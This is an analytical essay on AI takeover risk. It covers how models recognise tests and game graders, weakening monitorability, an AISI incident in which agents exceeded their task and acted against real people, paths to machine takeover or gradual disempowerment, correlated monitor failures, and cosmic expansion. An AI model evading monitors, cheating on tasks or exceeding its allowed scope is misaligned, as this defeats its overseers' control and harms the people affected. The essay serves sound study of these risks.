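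Reading a model's written reasoning is of limited help. OpenAI found that by the end of one reinforcement learning run, some of this reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a test. A model could also recognise a test but wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for obeying a dangerous instruction, when the right response was to refuse. Models also do not always write such thoughts down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training exercises, including cases where neither the task nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

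AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI considers oversight especially important because developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended. Developers commonly have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, so they depend on that reasoning staying informative.

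### What tests can tell us about far more capable systems

Some misbehaviour has happened outside invented scenarios. In August 2026 AISI reported that, in a small number of runs of one of its computer security tests, AI agents with internet access had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the industry. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls. The incident does not show that the agents wanted power, but the ape-language criticism applies less strongly here, since nobody had written a script that left the agents no other choice.

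Bad behaviour in present systems is stronger evidence about future ones than good behaviour is. A model that cheats despite its developers' efforts to prevent it is direct evidence that their methods do not reliably produce the goals they want. More capable systems will not necessarily have the same fault, but we cannot assume that greater capability will remove it. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would pass the same tests as a machine that cared about humans, as long as it was too weak to do without them. Tarsney's result also makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because it implies that agents have more reason to pursue power when they have a good chance of getting nearly all of it. No present model has had a realistic opportunity to take over the world, so no experiment has shown what one would do with that opportunity.

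Passing many tests doesn't show that a model will never fail in use. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. It could still fail up to about a thousand times in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise tests.

This does not make power-seeking the most likely explanation for good behaviour. Developers train current models on human writing and work to make them helpful. Most of the models' failures look like shortcuts on particular tasks, which a clearer instruction or a better reward often corrects. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that training now produces systems with shallow, changeable aims, some of which are wrong. The danger for far more capable systems is how further training could change those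 aims. Companies are giving models much more reinforcement learning, on longer and more varied tasks, and this kind of training seems most likely to turn a habit of scoring well into a lasting goal.

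## Would greater intelligence be enough to take control?

An agent with a good reason to seek power may still fail to get it. Besides intelligence, power depends on money, weapons, factories, allies and time, and humans now have nearly all of these. Nobody has seen a contest between humans and a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from smaller contests and from what we know about how people gain and lose control of societies.

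### Speed, copies and a place in the economy

MIRI points out that a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because one thought might take many more steps in a computer than in a brain. But current models already write text and code much faster than people, and MIRI sees no reason for this advantage to disappear once models can think as well as the best humans.

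Copying may matter more than speed. A developer with one trained system can run as many copies as the available computers allow. If 10,000 copies each worked 50 times as fast as a person, they would do 500,000 years of human work in a year. Copies might also trust one another more easily than people do. But they would not automatically share a goal. If each tried to get a high score for itself, as a reward-seeking model might, they would be rivals.

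By the time a superintelligence existed, people might have given it access to much of what it needed to take control. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems already trade shares, drive cars and operate military drones. People decide whether to grant such access, so they can withhold it.

### What thinking cannot replace

Much knowledge comes only from trying things out. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need a year. If a share *w* of a project is waiting that nobody can shorten, and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

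1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*w*. A better scientist needs fewer experiments and can replace some of them with calculations, so *w* would shrink, but probably not to zero. Someone who needs to know whether a drug is still safe after five years of use can't find out in a week without understanding the body well enough to simulate it.

Some systems are also hard to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Politics may be similar, which would spoil any long and intricate plan. But an agent can often cope with what it can't predict. People heat their houses without knowing next month's weather, and a machine could keep several options open and adjust as events unfolded.

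Extra intelligence can stop helping. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Persuasion, engineering and war surely leave more room for improvement, but nobody knows how much.

A machine would also depend on the human workers in power stations and chip factories until it could replace them with robots, and building enough robots would take a long time and be hard to hide. These obstacles make a takeover within days much less plausible. They count less against a takeover that takes years, because a machine could use that time to make itself useful, earn money and pay people to build what it needed.

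### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, we can measure how far skill makes up for a lack of resources by having the stronger player start without a piece. An older forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, estimated that without its queen, the chess program AlphaZero would play about as well as an ordinary club player, so a grandmaster should easily beat it. The post concluded that even an intelligence beyond all human ability could not overcome that handicap.

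An experiment seemed to confirm this. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, when it played without its queen. Titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Counting a queen as nine points, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and give Stockfish fewer pieces for setting traps.

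But Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, and no move helps much against a perfect opponent who has an extra queen. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* point out that programs designed for opponents who make mistakes do far better. Leela Chess Zero, a free program, has versions built to start with fewer pieces than the opponent, which avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, gives results in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The Leela project has published others in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the table, a draw counts as half a point for each side.

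| Human opponent | What Leela gave up | Basic time per player | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | A knight | 15 minutes | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | A knight | Long ("classical") game | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | A knight | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | A rook | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
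| 17 strong players in Jerusalem, none a grandmaster | A rook | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Its queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, and only Xiong came out ahead. The old forecast was therefore badly wrong about fast games. It was less wrong about slow ones, because extra time helps the weaker player, who has more pieces, more than it helps the stronger one. In Jerusalem, Leela faced up to 12 opponents at once and played much faster than they did, but nobody beat it without playing at least 97% accurately, as measured by Stockfish.

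From these games Kaufman estimates that, when the humans have plenty of time, Leela without a knight is an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600, and without a rook for a master rated about 2,400. Stockfish is rated about 3,700, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. If Leela at full strength is comparable, losing a knight lowers its rating by roughly 1,100 points and losing a rook by roughly 1,300, both more than the gap of about 800 points between Stockfish and the best human. So great skill can make up for a disadvantage that most players would consider hopeless, but only up to a point.

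One amateur, given an extra rook, used a simpler method to draw three games in a row against Leela. He blocked the centre of the board with pawns and moved his king back and forth. This was easier than it sounds because Leela tends to accept draws when it is behind. But someone who only needs to avoid losing may do well to limit a cleverer opponent's options instead of trying to outthink it.

The human in these matches may not consult another program. With such help and an extra knight, an ordinary club player would probably win, and in a real conflict humans would use whatever AI systems they could trust. But chess players see the whole board and cannot add pieces or recruit their opponent's, while the real world offers a clever agent many more ways to surprise its opponents. Humans would begin with a far larger advantage than an extra queen, but we cannot learn from chess how large an advantage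 they would need.

### How did a few hundred Spaniards conquer two empires?

People who think a small advantage could be enough often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used them to argue that a group with somewhat better technology and experience can take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men.

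Neither leader won with those men alone. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in June 1520 and killed several hundred Spaniards. He recovered with the help of Tlaxcala, a state that had long fought the Aztecs. Smallpox, which the Spanish had brought, then killed much of the population, including the new emperor. At the final siege, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war over who would succeed an emperor who may have died of a European disease. He too relied on local allies, who helped the Spanish survive a great Inca revolt in 1536. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives disease and divisions among native peoples more weight than Spanish weapons.

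Europeans were mostly lucky when disease helped their conquests. In tropical Africa, disease worked against them and kept most of them near the coast for centuries. The examples also leave out failed conquests, such as that of the Mapuche of southern Chile, who adopted horses, learned Spanish tactics and stayed largely independent until the nineteenth century.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas show that outsiders can exploit existing conflicts, though they aren't evidence about greater intelligence, since the Spanish were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons for joining Cortés and kept some privileges afterwards, but they had helped to establish a power that later ruled them too. A machine might similarly find people, companies or governments willing to help it against their rivals. Their help would make up for its having few resources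 of its own, but it would have to offer them something in return, and they might change their minds.

### One machine, many machines, or no seizure at all

The takeover Bostrom describes requires one system to pull far ahead, most likely by improving itself, and too quickly for humans or other machines to catch up or organise against it. This depends most on how well experiments and factories can keep pace with the system's thinking, because every delay gives rivals time. A system in this position would also have an unusually strong motive to take control, since Tarsney's theorem concerns agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

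If no system had such a lead, many might take control together, but they would have to find one another, agree and keep their agreement secret. Bales suggests that it would matter whether they could cooperate better with each other than with humans, and whether humans had anything to offer them. A machine that expected to gain little from the others might do better by reporting them.

The remaining path, gradual disempowerment, requires neither a decisive lead nor a conspiracy. Some people might even hand over control on purpose, as Moravec hoped. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that many people she has met in San Francisco see a benevolent AI ruler as one of the better outcomes. One person building such systems at a large AI company told her he didn't prefer this future but saw no other option.

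*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that slow drift and a single machine that pursues its goal relentlessly could both leave humans with formal authority that no longer has any effect. We therefore need to know exactly what humans would lose, as well as how they would lose it.

### Three ways to be powerless

Bales distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. If one party has power over another, the other is subject to it. But one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing any, as in Tarsney's example of the friends and their pizza. The arguments for instrumental convergence are about power to do things, so they don't directly imply that humans would lose any power. Machines would also have to gain or use their power in ways that reduced humans' power.

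Bales describes three forms this could take:

1. Domination: machines have illegitimate power over humans. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but with the players' consent and for their benefit.
2. Incapacitation: humans lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get enough food, shelter or company.
3. Disenfranchisement: humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

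Taking control from humans and spreading through the universe can happen separately. If machines left the Earth to humans but controlled the rest of the Milky Way, humans might live very well and govern themselves, yet they would have no say in nearly all of what their civilisation's successors did.

Domination by force may require machines of intermediate ability. A weak machine could not control humans, while a very strong one might not need their labour or fear their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Even within it, a machine might prefer to trade, because war is risky, humans would fight back with AI systems of their own, and paying people can be cheaper than forcing them.

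Incapacitation doesn't depend on this zone, because a machine could take the land and energy that people need even if its goals had nothing to do with people. Whether it would do so depends on how far its goals extend. A system whose only goal is to give good advice about one share trade in the next minute has little use for the world's farmland, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might have a use for it. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if machines have such far-reaching goals and vastly exceed human abilities, but that the arguments for expecting this are speculative.

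### How people could lose control without a fight

Bales sets aside cases in which nobody seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines these cases. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to function. If AI did most of the work, the systems would no longer need people, and people's deliberate influence over them would weaken.

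In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms serve people's wishes because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to push firms to hand over more and more tasks and decisions to AI. Regulation may add to the pressure, since employers pay taxes on human workers and must meet safety rules that don't apply to machines. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would make human workers scarcer and speed up their replacement. In one simple model, wages rise at first because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

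Humans could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose they direct 90% of spending and machines direct 10%. If human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and machine-directed spending by 30%, then after 20 years humans will spend about 80% more than before but direct only 8% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

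Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas spread through people, so a community that adopts a very destructive belief tends to fail, and the belief usually disappears with it. If machines could create and spread ideas by themselves, an idea could flourish even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in 2023. Users shared its conversations, later models were trained on them, and other companies' models can now easily imitate it.

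States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and often listen to their citizens less. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also listen to its citizens less. It would no longer need human soldiers or police officers either, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

These changes could reinforce one another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. All of this could happen without any machine seeking power, even if each one did exactly what its owner asked.

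### Would some people stay in charge?

People can delegate work without losing control. Kings and company directors delegate nearly everything, but they can dismiss the people who work for them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the argument confuses workers with humans. If machines earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their owners, who are human. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax them. Consumers with money can still reject a culture that harms them. Davidson accepts that most people could lose nearly all their influence this way, but sees no reason why the leaders of a few governments and companies would. Those leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether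 they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either leave a small group of humans in power or involve misaligned machines.

This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose control, though people who aren't in charge could still lose it. It also depends on formal owners keeping real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. The machines that run a company might likewise serve the company instead of the people nominally in charge, and a director who insisted on slower, human decisions might be replaced by one who didn't. But the example of kings also supports Davidson. English monarchs noticed that they were losing power and resisted, and Charles I was executed after losing a civil war. A similar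 struggle between humans and machines would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. He says they include feedback that makes problems worse, but none that would slow them down. People who expected to lose their jobs or their country would organise, vote, strike and perhaps fight, possibly long before the machines they feared existed. This seems right, and it makes a smooth decline less likely. But strikes work because employers need workers, so resistance would be most effective early, when the danger was least obvious.

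*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests taxation, redistribution and voting as remedies. It adds that taxes may discourage machines less than people, since machines may have no use for leisure. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that such measures would help, but they think redistribution makes it more important for people to keep control of the state, at a time when the state has less reason to respond to them. Davidson replies that a problem that develops slowly gives people time to understand it and to use AI to solve it. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, as long as people act before they lose the ability to.

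Others ask whether a peaceful decline in human influence would be so bad. In an online reply to Kulveit, Matthew Barnett compares humans to the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution, a loss few people now regret. The comparison omits that other humans replaced the aristocrats, whose descendants could still work and vote.

### Would rival machines and institutions keep one another in check?

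In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as a rival species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. According to a summary of the essay, they distinguish capability from power, arguing that humans owe their power to tools, not raw intelligence, and that AI gives them better tools. In their view, a capable system becomes powerful only if people give it access to things, and people can limit that access. They can, for example, audit and monitor a system, give it only the permissions its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

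Narayanan and Kapoor expect overseeing AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted organisations, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, so that no single failure is catastrophic. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that organisations take a long time to change how they work, even when everyone can use a new model immediately. So the rapid improvement of models since then doesn't by itself refute their view.

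Their argument applies well to a single rogue machine, which would face security teams, police forces and armies with AI systems nearly as capable as it is. But the argument depends on people being willing to keep these safeguards when doing without them would be cheaper. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China may remove such barriers. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, both countries create special economic zones with fewer rules to slow AI down.

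Humans may also have less control than they appear to. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee company heads leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Someone who approves decisions they can't judge keeps formal authority but little else, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

Several safeguards add little protection over one if they all fail in the same cases. If three monitoring systems each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous actions will get past all three. If they are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same 10%. Buying monitors from different companies would help, but less if those companies had trained them on similar data with similar methods.

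Even a balance of power among machines might not protect humans. In 1884 and 1885 the rival European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without inviting any Africans. Their rivalry made them cautious with one another, but they still took most of the continent. Siam, now Thailand, remained independent, partly because Britain and France each wanted a buffer between their colonies, and partly because its rulers negotiated skilfully and gave up territory. Competition among machines could protect humans in a similar way if some machines sided with humans or gained from leaving them alone.

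## Would such agents want to spread through the universe?

A machine that controlled the whole Earth would still have very little of what exists. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and the Milky Way alone contains at least a hundred billion stars. Most arguments about whether the machine would want the rest assume that it could build self-replicating probes. Bostrom points out that such an agent could gradually colonise much of the observable universe, provided nobody lived there, by building a single probe that worked. Even a slight reason to expand might then be enough. People disagree mainly about whether most agents would have such a reason, and whether anything would outweigh it.

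### Goals without an upper limit

For some goals, more resources always help. An agent that wants as many paperclips, digits of pi or happy people as possible gains from every extra star, because paperclips take metal, digits take computing power and people take up living space. The physicist Jay Olson, who models how civilisations might expand between galaxies, says the same of practically any final goal in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020).

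People mostly do not behave like this, but Bostrom thinks they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do. Once people have met their basic needs, they gather wealth largely for comfort and status, and a superintelligence without rivals would have nobody to impress. Bostrom argues that it could still want more matter than it needs to run its own mind, because the value of matter depends on what its owner can turn it into. An agent with mature technology could turn it into faster thought, backup systems or simulated civilisations, so matter would become both more useful to the agent and easier to collect. The agent would also have a reason to hurry. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) explains that the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps carrying matter out of reach.

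The claim that "practically any" goal would lead an agent to spread is still too strong. An agent might value untouched planets, or might have committed itself to not building probes. Bostrom lists both kinds of reason why a superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped. An agent might also already have all the resources it wants.

### How much would a satisfied agent risk?

Two imaginary agents show what difference this makes. The first has a utility equal to its resources, *R*, so twice as much is always twice as good. The second has a utility of

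1 − e^(−*R*/*R*₀),

where *R*₀ is a fixed amount that determines how quickly it becomes satisfied. This utility gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it. Both agents already hold ten times *R*₀, which gives the second a utility of 0.999955. Everything else in the universe could add only about 0.000045.

Suppose that expansion would eventually multiply either agent's resources by a billion, but that launching a probe carries a probability *q* of ruin, perhaps because it starts a war that the agent loses. The first agent launches if

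(1 − *q*) × 1,000,000,000 > 1,

so only near-certain ruin would deter it. The second launches if 1 − *q* is greater than 0.999955, so a risk of one in 22,000 is enough to keep it at home.

The cost of a launch has a different effect. Let *c* be the cost, and let *f* be the chance that the probe fails harmlessly, so that the agent loses only *c*. At present, the second agent falls short of perfect satisfaction by e^(−10). If it pays and the probe fails, it falls short by e^(−10 + *c*/*R*₀), and if the probe succeeds, by practically nothing. It therefore launches if *f* × e^(*c*/*R*₀) is less than 1, which means that

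*c* < *R*₀ × ln(1/*f*).

| | Agent that always wants more | Nearly satisfied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of losing everything that it would accept | 99.9999999% | 0.0045% |
| Most it would pay for a launch with a 50% chance of harmless failure | Everything it has | About 7% of what it has |

The nearly satisfied agent is very cautious, but it would not stay at home just to save resources. If a probe used a billionth of what it had, even one chance in ten million of success would justify a harmless launch. It would hold back only if expanding were dangerous, and it could also expand to reduce danger at home. If staying at home carried a 1% risk of losing everything, and a ring of distant outposts would halve that risk, the outposts would be worth about 0.005 to the agent. That is more than a hundred times the value it places on all the additional resources in the universe.

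*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) draws a more peaceful conclusion from goals of this kind. An agent that gains little by using extra resources itself loses little by giving them away or trading them, so it can cooperate more easily. This is encouraging for the agent's neighbors, but it is a weaker reason to expect the agent to leave empty space alone, because there is nobody there to trade with.

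To be satisfied, an agent must also have enough for all of its goals. Suppose the second agent has another goal with no upper limit, which now contributes only a billionth as much to its utility as the first. If its resources grew a billionfold, this minor goal would contribute as much as everything else combined. A machine with many modest goals might therefore still expand to pursue a single unlimited one.

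### Deadlines and impatience

A goal with a deadline gives an agent much less reason to spread to other stars. Bales's machine that advises on a single share trade has even less use for other stars than for farmland, since the nearest star after the Sun is more than four light years away. Developers could try to remove most of the motive by giving machines only short tasks. But people also want machines to produce lasting results, such as a cure that keeps working or a company that keeps growing, and one capable agent with an open-ended goal would be enough to begin an expansion.

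An agent might also care less about outcomes the further they are in the future. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, it multiplies the value of anything that arrives after *T* years by e^(−0.05*T*). A delay of about 830 years would then cancel out a return of a billion billion times the investment. Such an agent would not build even one probe to own the galaxy a million years from now.

However, it might still launch a probe to a nearby star. If the resources there became useful within 50 years, discounting would reduce their value to about 8%, so the launch would be justified if it returned 13 times the resources spent on it. Bostrom argues that an agent like this would then have no reason to stop. Discounting makes the resources gained by a probe launched in 100 million years almost worthless today, but it reduces the value of the resources spent on that probe by the same factor. If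 one step outwards is worth taking, a similar step is still worth taking later. An impatient agent could therefore colonise a galaxy step by step, even if it would never have committed the resources to do so in advance.

### Could caring about one planet be a reason to leave it?

Bostrom argues that even an agent whose final goal concerns only its home planet could have reason to expand into space. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Each addition might help less than the one before, but if further expansion also took fewer and fewer resources, Bostrom thinks the process could go on indefinitely.

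The two uses justify different amounts of expansion. A computer a thousand light years away would take at least two thousand years to answer a question, which is too slow to be useful for most purposes. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) gives such delays as a central reason to expect advanced civilisations to stay small. He argues that beyond a certain size, delays, noise and limited communication would make a civilisation less efficient. A small civilisation might still bring resources home from nearby systems without settling them.

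Defence could justify expanding much further, since an agent cannot be sure it is alone. But defensive probes might also provoke whoever they met. Bostrom says that the possibility of other superintelligences complicates the reasons for expansion in ways nobody fully understands. The local-goal argument is therefore quite strong for stars near an agent's home, but for distant galaxies it depends on threats that may not exist.

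Olson doubts that a machine would expand without anyone meaning it to. He accepts that controlling a superintelligence is a serious problem, but argues in *Capturing the cosmos* that confining it to a small region of space and time should be much easier to specify than making everyone happy. He is probably right that this is easier, but Bostrom's argument shows that a goal concerning only one place does not confine an agent to that place. Developers would have to limit where the machine acted, including through copies, probes and people working for it, and train it to respect that limit reliably.

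### Would machines inherit human ambitions?

Bostrom suggests that if engineers made a digital mind by copying a particular human brain in detail, we could predict some of its motives from that person's. He adds that copying the brain or improving the mind afterwards might easily corrupt those motives. Today's language models have a much looser link to human motives because they learn from human writing. That writing includes plans to settle the galaxy, but also monastic rules and pleas to leave wild places alone.

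Ćirković thinks machines would lose the human urge to expand. He traces the urge to biological pressures, such as having many healthy offspring and competing with other species for territory. Minds that could copy themselves at will would face none of these pressures. He finds it inconsistent to explain human conquest by natural selection and then expect conquest to continue among beings that natural selection no longer shapes. He also doesn't think humans have been especially expansionist. He counts no more than two dozen imperial powers in history, compared with countless city-states, though he calls this the weakest of his arguments.

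However, a motive can survive the conditions that produced it. People still like sugar even though it is no longer scarce, and a model could pick up the urge to expand from its training text. The greater weakness of the inheritance argument is that a model that can write like a conqueror may not want to conquer anything. Even if it did, its training might also have given it the opposite wish.

Inheritance could also work through obedience, if humans told machines to expand. Olson considers this more likely than an accident, because he thinks invoking superintelligence still leaves the question of why anyone would use it to expand. Nobody could expect to profit soon, since he estimates that the expansion would still be in its early stages after a thousand human lifetimes. But people could immediately feel that they were part of a story that covers billions of years, which Olson compares to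 religion. He expects the groups that pursue expansion to be small, secretive and cult-like. This is speculation about human psychology, but it describes how machines could spread through the universe without any ambition of their own.

### Restraint needs everyone, expansion needs one launch

Olson observes that even if most agents prefer to stay at home, expansion can begin with one isolated decision. A policy of not expanding therefore works only if everyone who could launch a probe agrees to it and keeps agreeing. He imagines a philosophy of restraint that dominates for a thousand years and then briefly goes out of fashion. If somebody releases a single probe during that lapse, the outcome for the universe is the same as if the philosophy had never existed.

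Even a small chance of launching a probe can add up across many parties and centuries. If 100 independent parties each have a 0.1% chance of launching one in any century, the chance that none does so in a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The chance that none does so in 5,000 years is less than 1%. The same reasoning applies to civilisations elsewhere, if there are any. According to Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024), Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that many civilisations with separate histories would all settle on the same policy.

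The calculation depends on the parties being independent. A single superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth, as in the kind of takeover Bostrom describes, could prevent everyone else from launching. If its own goals were stable and gave it no reason to expand, the chance of a launch might stay close to zero. Olson's point is therefore strongest where many humans or machines still have power of their own.

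An agent that wanted the universe left empty might still have to expand. Olson argues that the surest way to keep it empty would be to send out probes that occupy other worlds and do nothing there except stop anyone else from settling. An agent that wanted to use the universe would also have to consider rivals, because a faster probe launched later could overtake its own. A probe travelling at 51% of the speed of light would reach the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years before one travelling at 50%. An agent that wanted distant galaxies for itself would thus have a reason to prevent later launches from the Earth. Expansion could therefore be a motive for taking control of the planet, although people in this debate usually discuss it as something a machine would do afterwards.

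### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 advanced agents stay in their home systems and the last one settles a million. The expander then holds 99.9% of all occupied systems. Olson uses this kind of reasoning to answer the objection that advanced life would usually turn inwards. He does not dispute that it might, but says those who decide to expand will end up controlling essentially all the resources.

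*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* extends the idea from behaviour to values. An agent that values spreading as an end in itself will probably colonise more space than one that objects to polluting it, so the most powerful agents will tend to be those whose values favour taking territory.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models how selection would affect colonists once an expansion was under way. Colonies grow around stars and then launch "seeds" towards other stars, where the first to arrive takes possession. Suppose that only one seed in a thousand survives the journey. A colony can then expect to found one new colony as soon as it has the resources to launch a thousand seeds. If colonies at the front waited until they could launch more, one that launched a little sooner could get ahead of them and still leave descendants. At the very front, therefore,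 each colony founds just one other on average. Colonists who would rather stay and enjoy their star can survive and keep that preference, but they fall behind, so the front consists of those who left.

Hanson's result assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to work. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says the outcome depends on how well the colonists' descendants coordinate. If every probe carried the same goal and kept it, selection would have no variety to act on.

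Selection might also work in the opposite direction. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons capable of it, so only peaceful ones last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis thought that the distances between stars would limit growth, and that only civilisations that gave up material ambitions would survive those limits. These arguments apply better to quarrelling nations than to a machine that has already defeated or replaced its rivals. Settling empty space also doesn't require aggression, at least until two expanding civilisations meet.

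The selection argument shows almost beyond dispute that if some agents expand and nobody stops them, they would own most of the settled universe. It is much weaker evidence that a machine built on Earth would be among them. If there is only one such machine, whether it spreads depends on its own goals, which the success of expanders elsewhere wouldn't change. Selection also need not favour bad goals. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can spread as fast as one that wants only to spread, and start using the resources it has gained once the frontier has moved on. The agent that wants only to spread has an advantage only if doing anything else slows expansion.

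### Minds that prefer thought to territory

Martin Rees, Britain's former Astronomer Royal, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest that machine minds might be content to stay where they are. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue, much as Zador and LeCun did, that minds not shaped by natural selection need not be aggressive or expansionist. Electronic beings could last for a billion years while leading "quiet, contemplative lives". In The Conversation's *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological*, Rees says such minds might hibernate for billions of years until the universe is colder, because thinking is easier at low temperatures, or they could instead be expansionist.

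The main reply, from Bostrom, is that humans associate contemplation and indifference to possessions with wisdom, but by the orthogonality thesis a superintelligence could lack these qualities completely. Contemplation also requires energy, so a contemplative machine would not expand only if it were content with a limited amount of thought. A machine that wanted to think as much or for as long as possible would want the energy of more stars, just as one calculating digits of pi would.

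A few careless designers could also build machines that spread through the universe, even if most superintelligent machines had no wish to. Olson (2017) remarks in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even if advanced species tended to be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", a badly designed superintelligence might escape from one of them and expand. Such accidents could be among the largest visible events in the universe.

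Ćirković's argument for staying home does not depend on machines being wise. He contrasts an "empire-state", which grows by taking in more space, with a "city-state", which grows by using what it has more efficiently. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a burnt-out star could yield at least ten times as much, so an efficient civilisation could live on local supplies for a very long time. It could also shape a virtual world far more freely than a physical one. An empire would have to maintain forces that might turn against its own citizens, and its colonies would damage any life they found. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), he adds Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's proposal that fast growth across interstellar distances may be unsustainable, which would leave mostly compact civilisations that spread slowly if at all.

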